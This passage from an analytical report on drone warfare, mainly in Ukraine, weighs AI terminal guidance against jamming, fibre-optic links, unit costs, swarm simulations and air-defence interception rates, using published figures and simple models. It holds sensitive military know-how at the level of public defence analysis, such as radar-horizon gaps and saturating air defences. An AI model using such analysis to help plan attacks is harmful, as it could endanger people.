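| Satellite links | let crews search distant roads | same officer; Russian bloggers agree |
| On-board AI | finds targets and steers the last approach | combatants' accounts, no published hit rate |
| Strikes on air defence | more drones arrive | at least 107 strikes in about six months |
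| Plentiful supply | more launches | Omega's account |
| Russia's loss of Starlink | weakens Russian command and drone crews | cut off on 1 February |

The campaign's effect on the wider war is even harder to establish. RSIS connects the campaign with Russia's first monthly net loss of territory in years, which it dates to May, but the institute already records a net loss of 116 square kilometres in April. Russia's advance had slowed even earlier, to an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026 from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. RSIS reports that strikes on lorries had been rising since January, so the campaign may have contributed, but most of the slowdown came before the campaign's most intense month. The institute concludes that there was "no single reason" for Ukraine's success and also credits better planning and local superiority in drones.

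Russia had already shown that drones could disrupt supply lines without much AI. In 2025 its Rubikon drone centre attacked Ukrainian supply routes and helped Russian troops take Pokrovsk, although the whole battle lasted 22 months. Stepanenko found that neither side was using AI drones at scale during this period. Ukraine's campaign reached further and seems to have worked faster, but using drones to disrupt supply lines did not depend on AI.

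### Did AI decide the matter?

The case that algorithmic progress mattered is stronger for middle-strike drones than for FPV drones. The Lancet-3 of early 2024 and the Hornet of 2026 are both small fixed-wing drones with a camera and a lock-on function. The Lancet's lock was unreliable, while Hornet crews say theirs holds even when the target vehicle swerves. Better software probably explains much of that difference, though the cameras and chips may have improved too. RSIS argues that autonomous guidance makes a drone immune to jamming because the drone no longer needs a link to its operator.

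AI also has benefits unrelated to jamming. It lets a novice hit a moving vehicle, and the Azov officer said it lets crews launch several drones at once. These gains ease a shortage of skilled pilots, which is not a physical limit.

At short range, the evidence suggests that AI mattered because it relieved one specific constraint, jamming. Glass fibre did this sooner and without any AI, and the National Guard kept adopting it after the software had improved. At longer range, AI succeeded on drones that had also gained range and a satellite link. The same software would otherwise have been limited to targets near the front. Crews flying these drones without the software could still have seen distant lorries but would probably have hit fewer of them.

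Jamming seems to have become less important in the middle-strike campaign. The Azov officer estimated that it accounted for only about 10 per cent of Russian efforts against drones. Russia was relying more on nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns posted along the roads. The AI's success may explain this, since an army has little reason to invest in jammers that don't work. If so, making drones more resistant to jamming would bring little further benefit.

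A forecaster in 2024 who identified the radio link as the binding constraint would have had good reason to expect a large gain from anything that replaced it, and wire guidance would have been an obvious candidate. Makarchuk, who was forecasting from the AI side, also understood the bottleneck. He expected that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones at all, but two years later most of the National Guard's drones had a connection that nobody could jam.

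Russia may now be setting up a clearer test of how much the AI contributes. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing a Russian war correspondent, describes new devices that are supposed to cut drones off from Starlink along a major supply road, each covering about 20 square kilometres. The radius of that area is about 2.5 km, which is longer than the range at which most targeting software can lock on, so a Hornet would have to cross the gap and find its lorry without help from the crew. If the devices work and strikes on that road continue at the same rate, the AI deserves more of the credit than the satellite link, unless the crews have switched to one of the links that Azov is keeping secret.

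## Unit cost, numbers and swarms

An army that cannot improve its drones can still get more hits by launching more of them. Price limits how many it can buy, and a cheap drone that usually misses may cost more per hit than an expensive one.

### What one hit costs

Cost per effect is total spending on a weapon divided by the number of successful strikes. For a single-use drone, that is the price divided by the hit rate. Jajcay put the materiel for one FPV sortie at about $500. With 43 per cent of sorties hitting, each hit cost about $1,160. Counting the quarter of drones that could not take off as total losses raises the cost per hit to about $1,550.

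The $150 guidance module that Makarchuk described adds 30 per cent to the price of a $500 drone. It would have lowered the cost per hit for Jajcay's team only if the team's hit rate had risen by more than the same proportion, to above 56 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other hit rates that developers, pilots and interviewees have reported, and to the 65 per cent estimated for Jajcay's team without jamming.

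| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
| With module, if it only defeats jamming | $650 | 65% | $1,000 |
| With module, at the developers' rate | $650 | 80% | $810 |
| With 10 km of cable, if it only defeats jamming | $1,000 | 65% | $1,540 |
| Basic, weak pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,330 |
| With module, weak pilot | $650 | 75% | $870 |

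The module cuts the cost per hit by 14 to 30 per cent for Jajcay's team and by 74 per cent for the weak pilot. An army with many new pilots therefore has the most to gain from cheap guidance software.

The cable looks worse. Jajcay reported in 2025 that 10 km of it roughly doubled the price of a drone, so it is worth buying only where a basic drone hits less than about a third of the time. Night vision also doubled the price, but it should be judged against the night-time hit rate of a drone without it, which is almost zero. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day.

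Whether FPV drones are cheap depends on which weapon they replace. Mortars are often cheaper than either kind of drone. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so a crew can fire 11 shells at a target for less than Jajcay's team spent per hit. Howitzers are more expensive to use. Western 155 mm shells cost around $3,000 or more each, so the eight to ten rounds that Watling says a soft target requires would cost at least $24,000.

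In Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026), Artem Veselov complains that both manufacturers and buyers start by asking how cheap a drone can be, and argues that the cheapest drone rarely gives the cheapest result. His argument is strongest when something other than money is scarce. If radio channels limit a sector to 24 sorties an hour, basic drones with a 43 per cent hit rate score about 10 hits an hour, while drones with a 65 per cent hit rate score nearly 16. A commander who needs the extra hits may sensibly pay more per hit.

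Headlines usually compare the price of a drone with the price of its target. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reported one such strike in July. At those prices, 47,000 drones could miss for each helicopter destroyed and the total would still cost less than the helicopter. But helicopters are rare targets, and the comparison leaves out every drone that missed a lorry or an empty trench that week, whereas cost per effect averages over all the drones used.

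### Do drones get cheaper as armies build more?

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building aeroplanes fell with experience. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). The aircraft industry long used 20 per cent as a rule of thumb, which corresponds to b = 0.32. Ten doublings at that rate would cut unit cost by about 89 per cent.

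Annual output of Ukrainian FPV drones rose roughly 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, which implies about ten doublings. Under the simple version of the law, a drone that costs $400 now should have cost almost $4,000 in 2022. But FPV drones sold for roughly $400 to $500 in 2023, so the simple version fails badly.

A likely reason is that Ukrainian workshops assembled drones from motors, cameras and batteries that Chinese factories were already making in huge numbers for hobbyists and other industries. Doubling Ukrainian assembly did not double world output of small electric motors, and most of the learning that made the parts cheap had happened before the war.

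The later figures fit a modest learning effect. Cumulative Ukrainian output roughly tripled during 2025, and the Defence Procurement Agency's *DPA supplied 1 million FPV drones to the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2025) reports that the agency delivered over a million drones in seven months of that year. If cost fell from $500 to $400 over the same period, it fell by about 12 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. The real fall may be smaller, because Jajcay's $500 covers all the materiel for a sortie, while Chiu's $400 may be for the drone alone.

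Some savings came from competitive bidding rather than experience. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million (roughly $12 million) by specifying what an FPV drone had to do and letting eight companies bid, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *MoD Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million*. The ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* puts the value of drone contracts in the first half of 2026 at twice that of a year earlier, with FPV drones the largest share. Unless prices have dropped much more than the published figures suggest, Ukraine has obtained more drones mainly by spending more.

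Manufacturers can also use experience to build a better drone at the same price. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, puts the Vyriy 15 in the $500 class. The drone has terminal guidance and reportedly hit a target at 110 km. If that price is correct, buyers now get nearly six times the range of a basic drone for the same money. But the price may not include the changes that made the record flight possible.

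The price of fibre-optic cable, by contrast, has risen. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that Ukraine made these deliveries in under four months, nearly three times the previous year's pace. It also describes sharp swings in component prices that put contracts at risk. In November 2026 the Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing the Financial Times, reported that the fibre had become seven times as expensive. Fibre for a reel that used to cost $50 would now cost $350, more than the $250 that a complete remedy for jamming was worth to Jajcay's team. Wright's law describes production costs over years, but when demand exceeds factory capacity, prices can rise until new factories are built.

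### Prices of larger drones

Prices of long-range drones have fallen much further than those of FPV drones, but the figures are for different models. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* gives estimates of $110,000 to $300,000 for Ukrainian models, depending on range and payload, and about $270,000 for the one Ukraine uses most in strategic strikes. Euromaidan Press puts the price of the FP-1 at about $50,000. A cheaper design probably explains more of that fivefold difference than experience making the older model.

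According to documents leaked in 2024, Iran charged Russia about $193,000 for each Shahed drone in an order of 6,000. By 2025, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was building its own version for about $70,000. If unit cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, that output would have had to grow 23-fold to produce the drop. Russia did greatly expand production, but the $193,000 is a selling price and the $70,000 a production cost, so part of the difference must be Iran's profit margin.

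Middle-strike drones are the hardest to test because few unit prices are public. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, won a $500 million Pentagon contract, but the contract also covers interceptors and a smaller attack drone, so the Hornet's unit price can't be worked out from the total. Comparing prices across drone types is also risky, as the Ukrainian site LB.ua explained in August 2026 after a Facebook quarrel over what the manufacturers Skyfall and Fire Point charge.

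### The American attempt to buy its way down the curve

The US Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy one-way attack drones in four phases, depends on prices falling as orders grow. Each phase starts with a "Gauntlet", in which soldiers fly competing companies' drones, and the winners receive orders at a price the Pentagon set in advance. Owen West, who now heads the Defense Innovation Unit, wrote in Senate testimony that prices would fall over the four phases while volume and capability rose.

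The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, from December 2025. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists the phase II prices, and the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives the newer target for the last phase.

| Phase | Drones | Price per drone |
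|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 30,000 | $5,000 |
| Phase II, long range | 30,000 | $4,500 |
| Phase II, close quarters | 30,000 | $3,500 |
| Phase IV, original plan | 150,000 | $2,300 |
| Phase IV, June 2026 target | 150,000 | about $3,000 |

MeriTalk gives the planned total as 340,000 drones, about 11 times the first order. If the unit price falls from $5,000 to $2,300 over that growth, it drops 20 per cent with each doubling of total orders, the same as the old rule of thumb for aircraft. If the final price is $3,000, the drop is 14 per cent per doubling. The average phase II price of $4,000, after a tripling of total orders, implies 13 per cent, close to the estimate for Ukrainian FPV drones.

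The buyer set these prices, so they show what officials hoped for and what companies would accept. A company might sell at a loss to win a place in the market. The implied rates are also too low if the winners had already built many drones for other customers, because the programme's orders would then double their experience fewer times.

Phase II also changed the product by barring batteries and motors from China and other restricted countries, which raises costs. Companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 phase I drones by 25 August 2026, and Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of permitted components.

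The munition adds $3,250, bringing the price of an armed long-range drone to $7,750. Even if every drone hit, each hit would cost almost seven times what it cost Jajcay's team. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American price also covers spare parts, training and a share of the ground equipment, and the warhead must weigh at least 2 kg. But production experience that makes the airframe cheaper can reduce the combined price only so far. If the drone cost $2,300, the munition would account for nearly 60 per cent of the total.

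Performance seems to have improved quickly. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials as writing that only 24 per cent of drones reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet, whereas all 11 long-distance models reached 15 km in the second. Some of that gain comes from selection. Companies in the first Gauntlet had to enter one drone for both long-range and urban missions, while those in the second could specialise. The organisers also held a qualifying event before the second Gauntlet and excluded any long-range model that could not fly 10 km. The first figure counts drones while the second counts models, so a model might pass even if some of its drones fell short.

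An army can spread the purchase price of a reusable drone over many flights, so the cost per attack depends on how many flights the drone survives. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* reports a plan to spend $32 million on 1,200 bomber drones, or about $26,700 each. If each flight drops one $100 munition, a bomber has to survive 67 flights before it costs as little per attack as a $500 FPV drone. If each flight drops four munitions on separate targets, 17 flights are enough. A bomber's survival rate therefore affects its cost per attack more than a modest discount on its price would.

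### When numbers count for more than quality

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple models of how numbers and quality combine in battle. In the first, fighting consists of duels, so extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Each side's strength is then its quality multiplied by its number, which gives the linear law. In the second, everyone can fire at any enemy, and a larger force both deals more damage and spreads the damage it receives over more targets. Each side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are still firing:

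losses of A per minute = b × B
losses of B per minute = a × A

In the square law, A and B are the numbers of units on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemies. The quantity a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

Suppose 300 drones that can shoot fight 200 equally good ones until one side has none left.

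| | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among the 300 | 100 | 224 |
| Quality the 200 would need for a draw | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |

If a drone costs twice as much, an army with a fixed budget can buy half as many. Under Lanchester's linear law, the more expensive drone has to be twice as good to be worth buying, and under his square law it has to be four times as good. The square law is the usual mathematical argument for preferring large numbers of cheap drones.

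Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, fits most drones in Ukraine poorly. An FPV drone doesn't shoot at enemy FPV drones, and it can destroy at most one target because it is lost in the attack. Twice as many drones therefore produce about twice as many hits, and cost per effect assumes this linear relationship. Doubling the number of drones can more than double the hits when defenders can engage only a few at once, but it can add fewer hits when the drones jam one another's radio channels or run out of targets.

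### A simulation of two swarms

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) tests how numbers, weapons and algorithms trade off when drones shoot at one another. In the first simulation, an attacking swarm flies towards a valuable target and a defending swarm launches from beside it. Drones on each side keep together without colliding. Each drone fires at its nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls smoothly with distance. The attackers try to fly round the defenders, while the defenders head straight for the middle of the attacking swarm.

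That difference in behaviour matters a good deal. In one run, 40 attackers destroyed all 40 defenders, which had the same weapons, and then destroyed the target.

Clark and colleagues ran the simulation with 50 to 100 attackers, 30 to 400 defenders and many combinations of weapon range and rate of fire. Nearly all the results fell on one curve once they replaced the actual number of attackers with an effective number:

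effective attackers = A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The factor A depends on weapon range. When r, the defenders' range divided by the attackers' range, is more than about 0.6, A is roughly 5 × e^(−1.8r).

According to the paper, the defenders win when they number about twice the effective attackers. That threshold is approximate, because about a fifth of the attackers still survive at that point if the fitted curve is read with natural logarithms. A commander who had to stop every attacker would need more defenders.

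The paper applies the formula to a choice between two defensive drones against 50 attackers whose weapons have a range of 6 units. The first drone fires twice as fast as the attackers but has a range of only 4. The second matches the attackers in both rate of fire and range. According to the formula, the defender needs about 99 of the first or 83 of the second. Increasing the range by 50 per cent is therefore worth slightly more than doubling the rate of fire, and a planner should be willing to pay up to 20 per cent more for each of the longer-range drones.

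For a draw, Lanchester's square law implies an exponent of 0.5 and his linear law an exponent of 1. The simulated battle's exponent of 0.6 is close to the square law, as expected when many drones can fire at many others. This result would probably not carry over to interceptor drones that destroy a target by ramming it, since each can make only one kill.

### The range below which numbers hardly help

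When the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the effective number of attackers jumps by a factor of 10 to 100 in one passage of the paper, and by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in another. Even at a factor of 10, an attack by 50 drones would be as hard to stop as one by 500, and the defenders might need a thousand drones. The critical value is about the same whatever the range of the attackers' weapons.

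Clark and colleagues think the critical range is related to how far attackers stay from defenders. If attackers stay far enough away, they are rarely within reach of short-range weapons, and adding drones with the same weapons does not solve this. The team did not vary the avoidance distance, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

This seems to support forecasting by physical limits, because no affordable number of drones makes up for a weapon with too little range. But the range the defenders need depends on how the attackers avoid them, which software controls. Better attacking algorithms could presumably raise that range, and the defenders could try to lower it by cutting the attackers off instead of flying at the middle of the swarm.

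The other simulations in the paper give coordination more credit. In one, underwater drones search an area while some of them are lost. Their effective number is

speed × sensor range × number of drones / (loss rate × area)

so doubling the sensor range helps as much as doubling the number of drones. When neighbouring drones could share what they had found and take over from lost ones, they needed only about a tenth of that effective number to cover 80 per cent of the area. Sensors would have to reach ten times as far to give the same benefit.

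In the third simulation, defenders chase targets that scatter. Stopping eight times as many attackers took about four times as many defenders with a standard method of assigning targets. Optimised flight paths reduced this to about twice as many. Clark and colleagues call this result preliminary and warn that the optimisation may be too slow to use in a real battle.

All of these benefits depend on generous assumptions. The standard method of assigning targets needs perfect communication or perfect knowledge of the situation, and none of the simulations includes delays or lost messages. The search drones had enough battery that endurance hardly affected the results. The model therefore leaves out almost all the effects of limited energy and radio links, two of the limits that have mattered most in Ukraine. Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found a universal law, and they say their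 exponents may not describe real engagements. The study is better evidence that coordination can greatly help drones with enough range, endurance and communication than that it can make up for a lack of them.

### Swarms and crowds

Many of the attacks that journalists call swarms involve no coordination between the drones. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025, but they flew separately along routes that planners had chosen. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases that June, it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Light shows put more than ten thousand drones in the air together, but each drone follows a script and does not react to the others.

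Swarms used in combat have been much smaller. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 missions. People chose the target area, and the drones decided among themselves when each would strike. The unit usually flew three drones together, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. Other units had used up to eight, and Swarmer had tested 25. Eight is the largest clearly documented number used in combat, but units may have flown larger groups since then.

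Peacetime exercises have reached similar sizes. Each team had up to 25 drones in a competition between American military academies that inspired the third simulation by Clark and colleagues. The rules of the second Gauntlet listed swarming as a possible advantage but did not require it. They also listed the simpler ability of one operator to control several drones at once, which reduces the number of pilots needed even if the drones do not coordinate with one another.

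Armies may have managed without swarms because coordinating drones gains less when many of them miss, and pilots can capture much of that gain by talking to one another, without any software. Suppose ten drones attack ten identical targets, and each drone picks one at random. If every drone hits its target, they destroy 6.5 targets on average, because some drones choose the same one. Drones that divided the targets among themselves would destroy all ten, a gain of 54 per cent. If only 43 per cent of drones hit, they destroy an average of 3.6 targets when choosing at random and 4.3 when dividing them up, a gain of 21 per cent.

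Coordination is therefore more useful as drones become more reliable. It should also be more useful in large attacks, where people would struggle to divide up hundreds of targets by voice, and against defences that drones could overload by arriving together from several directions.

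## Air defence and falling success rates

Drones that arrive together can overload a defence only while the defender has too few radars, missiles and guns, and the defender can buy more. A drone's chance of reaching its target can therefore fall even as the drone and its software improve. Neither a physical-limits forecast nor an AI-trend forecast predicts how many weapons the enemy will place along the route.

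### An old contest between hiding and finding

Radar and guided missiles have made flying over a capable enemy extremely dangerous since the 1960s. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue that this danger turned air warfare into a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones are still part of it. An aircraft has little to hide behind and stands out on radar against an empty sky. A ground radar can be hidden among hills and trees, but it has to transmit to detect anything. According to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), an enemy can generally detect a radar from 50 per cent further away than the radar can detect objects.

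Success therefore depends on decoys, jamming, trained crews and good links between radars and launchers, as well as the aircraft. Calcara and colleagues describe how Turkish drones did great damage around Idlib in Syria in early 2020, while Turkish forces jammed Syrian radars and located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians switched from mobile phones to paper messages.

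The argument concerns drones that weigh over 600 kg, fly at medium altitude for many hours and return to base. Lawfare applied it to the Gray Eagle, an American drone of this kind, and quoted a Ukrainian pilot who said Russian air defences had a 90 per cent chance of shooting it down. At that risk per flight, a Gray Eagle would last 1.1 flights on average.

Marcel Plichta argues that sceptics underrate the strategic value of drones because they assume drones are easy to shoot down. He studied Ukraine's one-way attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025, and found that the drones imposed severe costs despite being vulnerable to air defence. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, supports the sceptics, arguing that Ukraine's growing use of drones has brought no decisive strategic advantage, partly because Russia also built a drone arsenal.

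Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Heavy losses make a reusable aircraft worth millions of dollars useless, but an army loses every one-way drone it launches, even those that hit their targets. Defences could stop most drones, as Calcara and colleagues argue, and the rest could still justify the expense, as Plichta argues. Whether they do depends on how much the army spends for each drone that gets through and how much damage that drone does.

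### The cost of getting one drone through

Ukrainian officers told RUSI in October 2025 that when they sent 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended Russian target, around 10 reached it. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each.

Each arrival costs between $200,000 (100 × $20,000 / 10) and $1.2 million (150 × $80,000 / 10). The cost per arrival that does significant damage is higher because, according to RUSI, the small warheads often do negligible harm that Russia can quickly repair.

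Drones that Russia shoots down can still help Ukraine. RUSI describes attacks in which Ukraine sent over 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences there before launching cruise missiles or larger drones. Shooting down drones also uses up Russian missiles. Militarnyi reports that Russia has had to fit Osa launchers with outdated naval missiles, and that Buk launchers often carry only one or two missiles.

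If Ukraine doubled the size of a drone attack, the number of drones that got through would depend on how the defence fails. Suppose 10 of 120 drones get through. If each drone has the same small chance of getting through regardless of the attack's size, 20 of 240 would do so. If the defenders can stop 110 drones before running out of missiles, 130 of 240 would get through. Real defences probably fall somewhere between the two, so a forecaster who knows only the success rate cannot predict the result of a larger attack.

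### The FP-1 from 70 per cent to 10

Fire Point's FP-1, the cheap long-range drone that reached Siberia in 2026, succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when it entered service in late 2024. By June 2026 its success rate had fallen to 10 per cent, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. The company saw initial signs of a recovery but gave no figure. Each drone costs $50,000, so the fall raised the cost per success from about $71,000 to $500,000.

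The range of Ukraine's strikes grew while their success rate fell, so worse hardware is an unlikely explanation. Russian defences improved, but Ukraine may also have chosen harder targets or flown further over defended territory, and either would lower the rate.

Large attacks also worked despite a low success rate. *Fire Point hails FP-1 UAV success in St Petersburg strikes, details projects* reports Fire Point's claim that FP-1s made at least 20 successful strikes in St Petersburg on 3 June 2026. At a 10 per cent success rate, that would have taken about 200 drones, fewer than the 300 FP-1s and FP-2s the company claims to build in a day.

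AI seems to have played a small part in this. In InternetUA's *В Fire Point розповіли, скільки ракет можуть нести дрони FP-1 та FP-2* (2026), Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said the company's drones use AI to compare the camera view with a map and correct the final approach. She did not think this substantially changed how Ukraine uses them. She also said the drones could carry eight old unguided rockets to help counter the mobile teams that hunt them.

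### Altitude, speed and warning time

Radar usually needs a clear line to its target, so the curve of the Earth hides a low drone. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which a radar can see it is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √drone height)

with both heights in metres. The table assumes an antenna 10 metres up, a propeller drone at 180 km/h and a jet drone at 400 km/h, both flying straight towards the radar.

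| Drone's altitude | Radar horizon | Warning, propeller | Warning, jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 42 km | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 m | 197 km | 66 minutes | 30 minutes |

These are upper limits, because hills block the view and a small drone may reflect too little energy for the radar to detect it at long range.

A radar with a 42 km horizon covers about 5,600 square kilometres. Covering European Russia's roughly 4 million square kilometres against low drones would take over 700 such radars, even without overlaps. This helps explain how a handful of slow drones can cross half of Russia while most of those sent at a defended site fail. A radar plane at 9,000 metres could detect the same low drone from about 420 km, but it costs far more and cannot stay up all the time.

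Software can give air defence crews earlier warning by combining reports from many sensors, as Ukraine's acoustic network does. It can also help an attacker plan a route through gaps in sensor coverage. In both cases the benefit depends on where the sensors are.

### Interceptor drones

Missiles that can stop an aircraft or a ballistic missile are an expensive way to stop a Shahed. RUSI notes that one interceptor built for ballistic missiles may cost as much as 100 Shaheds. The cost-exchange ratio compares what the two sides spend:

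cost-exchange ratio = (price of interceptor / chance that it succeeds) / price of attacking drone

The defender spends less than the attacker when the ratio of the cost per kill to the cost of the target is below one. A Russian-built Shahed costs $70,000, and an interceptor drone is assumed to cost $3,000. If three in ten interceptors succeed, each kill costs $10,000 and the ratio is 0.14. The defender would break even at a success rate of about 4 per cent. A missile that costs as much as 100 Shaheds has a ratio of at least 100 when used against them.

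The cost ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would hit. Firing a $7 million missile at a $70,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station and the defender has enough missiles left for the next attack. Cheap interceptor drones also can't fully replace expensive missiles, because they lack the acceleration and altitude to stop a ballistic missile. UK Defence Journal reports that Ukraine has put its Octopus interceptor into serial production and uses another, the Sting, against jet drones, but still depends on Western Patriot missiles.

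Faster targets are much harder to intercept. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and its crew needs four minutes to identify a target and launch. Fourteen minutes' warning of a low propeller drone leaves enough time to fly 50 km, if the battery allows, but about six minutes' warning of a jet leaves enough for only 12 km. The interceptor can chase a Shahed from behind, but it has to meet a jet from the front or side because it is too slow to catch up.

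Software becomes more useful as the interceptor and its target approach each other faster. An interceptor and a jet drone flying towards each other close at 700 km/h, so the gap shrinks by nearly 50 metres in the quarter of a second that a pilot takes to react. When an interceptor chases a Shahed from behind, the gap shrinks by about 8 metres in that time. Terminal guidance should therefore help most against jets, but it cannot give the crew more warning.

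### Ukraine against jet-powered drones

Ukraine stopped 84 per cent of Russian drones in November 2025 and 81 per cent in December, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December, or 17 per cent. But 38 per cent of the drones that month were decoys. If the launch total includes the decoys and all the hits came from armed drones, about 28 per cent of the armed drones hit.

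Russia then used more jet drones. By 26 September 2026 it had launched over 2,730 of them that month, and Ukraine had shot down or jammed more than 1,500, or 55 per cent, according to УНН's *Зеленский заявил, что сейчас уровень перехвата реактивных "шахедов" составляет 55%* (2026). Two days later, President Zelenskyy put the interception rate for all strike drones at about 70 per cent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of older propeller drones that Ukraine stopped. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 2,722 propeller Shaheds and 1,935 jets for the month. If Ukraine stopped 70 per cent of both types together and 55 to 60 per cent of the jets, it must have stopped about 80 to 87 per cent of the propeller drones. A jet was therefore about two to three times as likely to get through. The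 jet engine gave the drones this advantage but reduced their range.

Within days the rate looked very different, with reports that Ukraine was intercepting more than 80% of Russian jet drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) describes a daytime raid in which Ukraine stopped 146 jet drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* covers the following day, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) covers 7 October.

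The improvement may be real, since Ukraine was expanding interceptor production. But the 55 per cent figure was an average over most of a month, while the later figures are for single days, two of which were reported as records. Ukraine stopped about 435 more jets between the count on 26 September and the end of the month. Even if its success rate over those days was 84 per cent, the rate for all of September would have been only about 60 per cent.

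Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reported that Russia still planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents Zelenskyy cited.

### Guided bombs recovered their accuracy

Success rates can rise again when the attacker finds a countermeasure. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) summarises a study in which the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted bomb craters in satellite images. Russia mostly aims at buildings, trenches and tree lines, so accurate bombing should leave more craters outside farm fields than chance would. Near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected by chance. On the Huliaipole front from May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5.

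The two areas are not quite comparable. Near Selydove, the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. Fields must therefore have covered more of the land near Huliaipole, where the ratio reached 3.5, and this raises the ratio for the same accuracy. A simple model that allows for the difference assumes that some bombs hit targets outside the fields and the rest fall at random. Under this model, the craters near Selydove imply that 14 per cent of the bombs there were accurate. If a quarter of the land near Huliaipole lay outside fields, ratios of 2 and 3.5 would imply 33 and 83 per cent. Accuracy seems to have risen a good deal, although the researchers do not know where Russia was aiming.

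They credit better satellite-navigation antennas. These noise-cancelling arrays are too heavy for most small drones, but a half-tonne bomb can carry them. In theory, each extra element lets a receiver cancel one more jammer. The antennas on Russian bombs had four elements before March 2024, eight from then on and twelve by April 2025. Russia has since begun mass production of a version with sixteen. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, possibly because Ukraine had begun to adapt its jamming.

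The software company Shield AI promotes autonomy as a different remedy. Aviation Week journalist Trimble reported that Tseng, an executive selling the company's software, said jamming had cut the success rate of satellite-guided weapons to less than 5 per cent, while the best autonomous weapons now exceeded 75 per cent. The low figure is plausible, because RUSI found that the hit rate of American GMLRS guided rockets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to around 8 per cent in 2025. But the Russian bombs show that an attacker can also recover accuracy with a better antenna.

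### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 44 days persuaded many analysts that drones had transformed war. Early in the fighting, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 air-defence systems, and Armenia eventually lost about a third of its tanks. According to the count Calcara and colleagues use, Armenia shot down only 26 drones, including two Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s.

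Yet air defences in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same drone models. Most of Armenia's missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Some could not track small targets, and others could not reach the TB2's altitude. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the decoys. Azerbaijan then destroyed those radars with missiles and one-way drones, while Turkish jammers blinded others.

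Azerbaijan was also much richer and spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, compared with Armenia's $638 million. Later in the war, Armenia fielded newer Buk and Tor missiles and a Russian jamming system, and the drones became less effective. These defences came too late and were too few to change the outcome. Fog grounded the drones during the decisive battle for the town of Shusha, which Azerbaijani special forces took in close combat.

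### Iran's drones in 2026

In its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iran also launched drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In the first days, the United Arab Emirates' defence ministry reported that it had detected more than 500 Iranian drones and intercepted over 90 per cent of them. The count is the government's own and dates from when its missile stocks were fullest.

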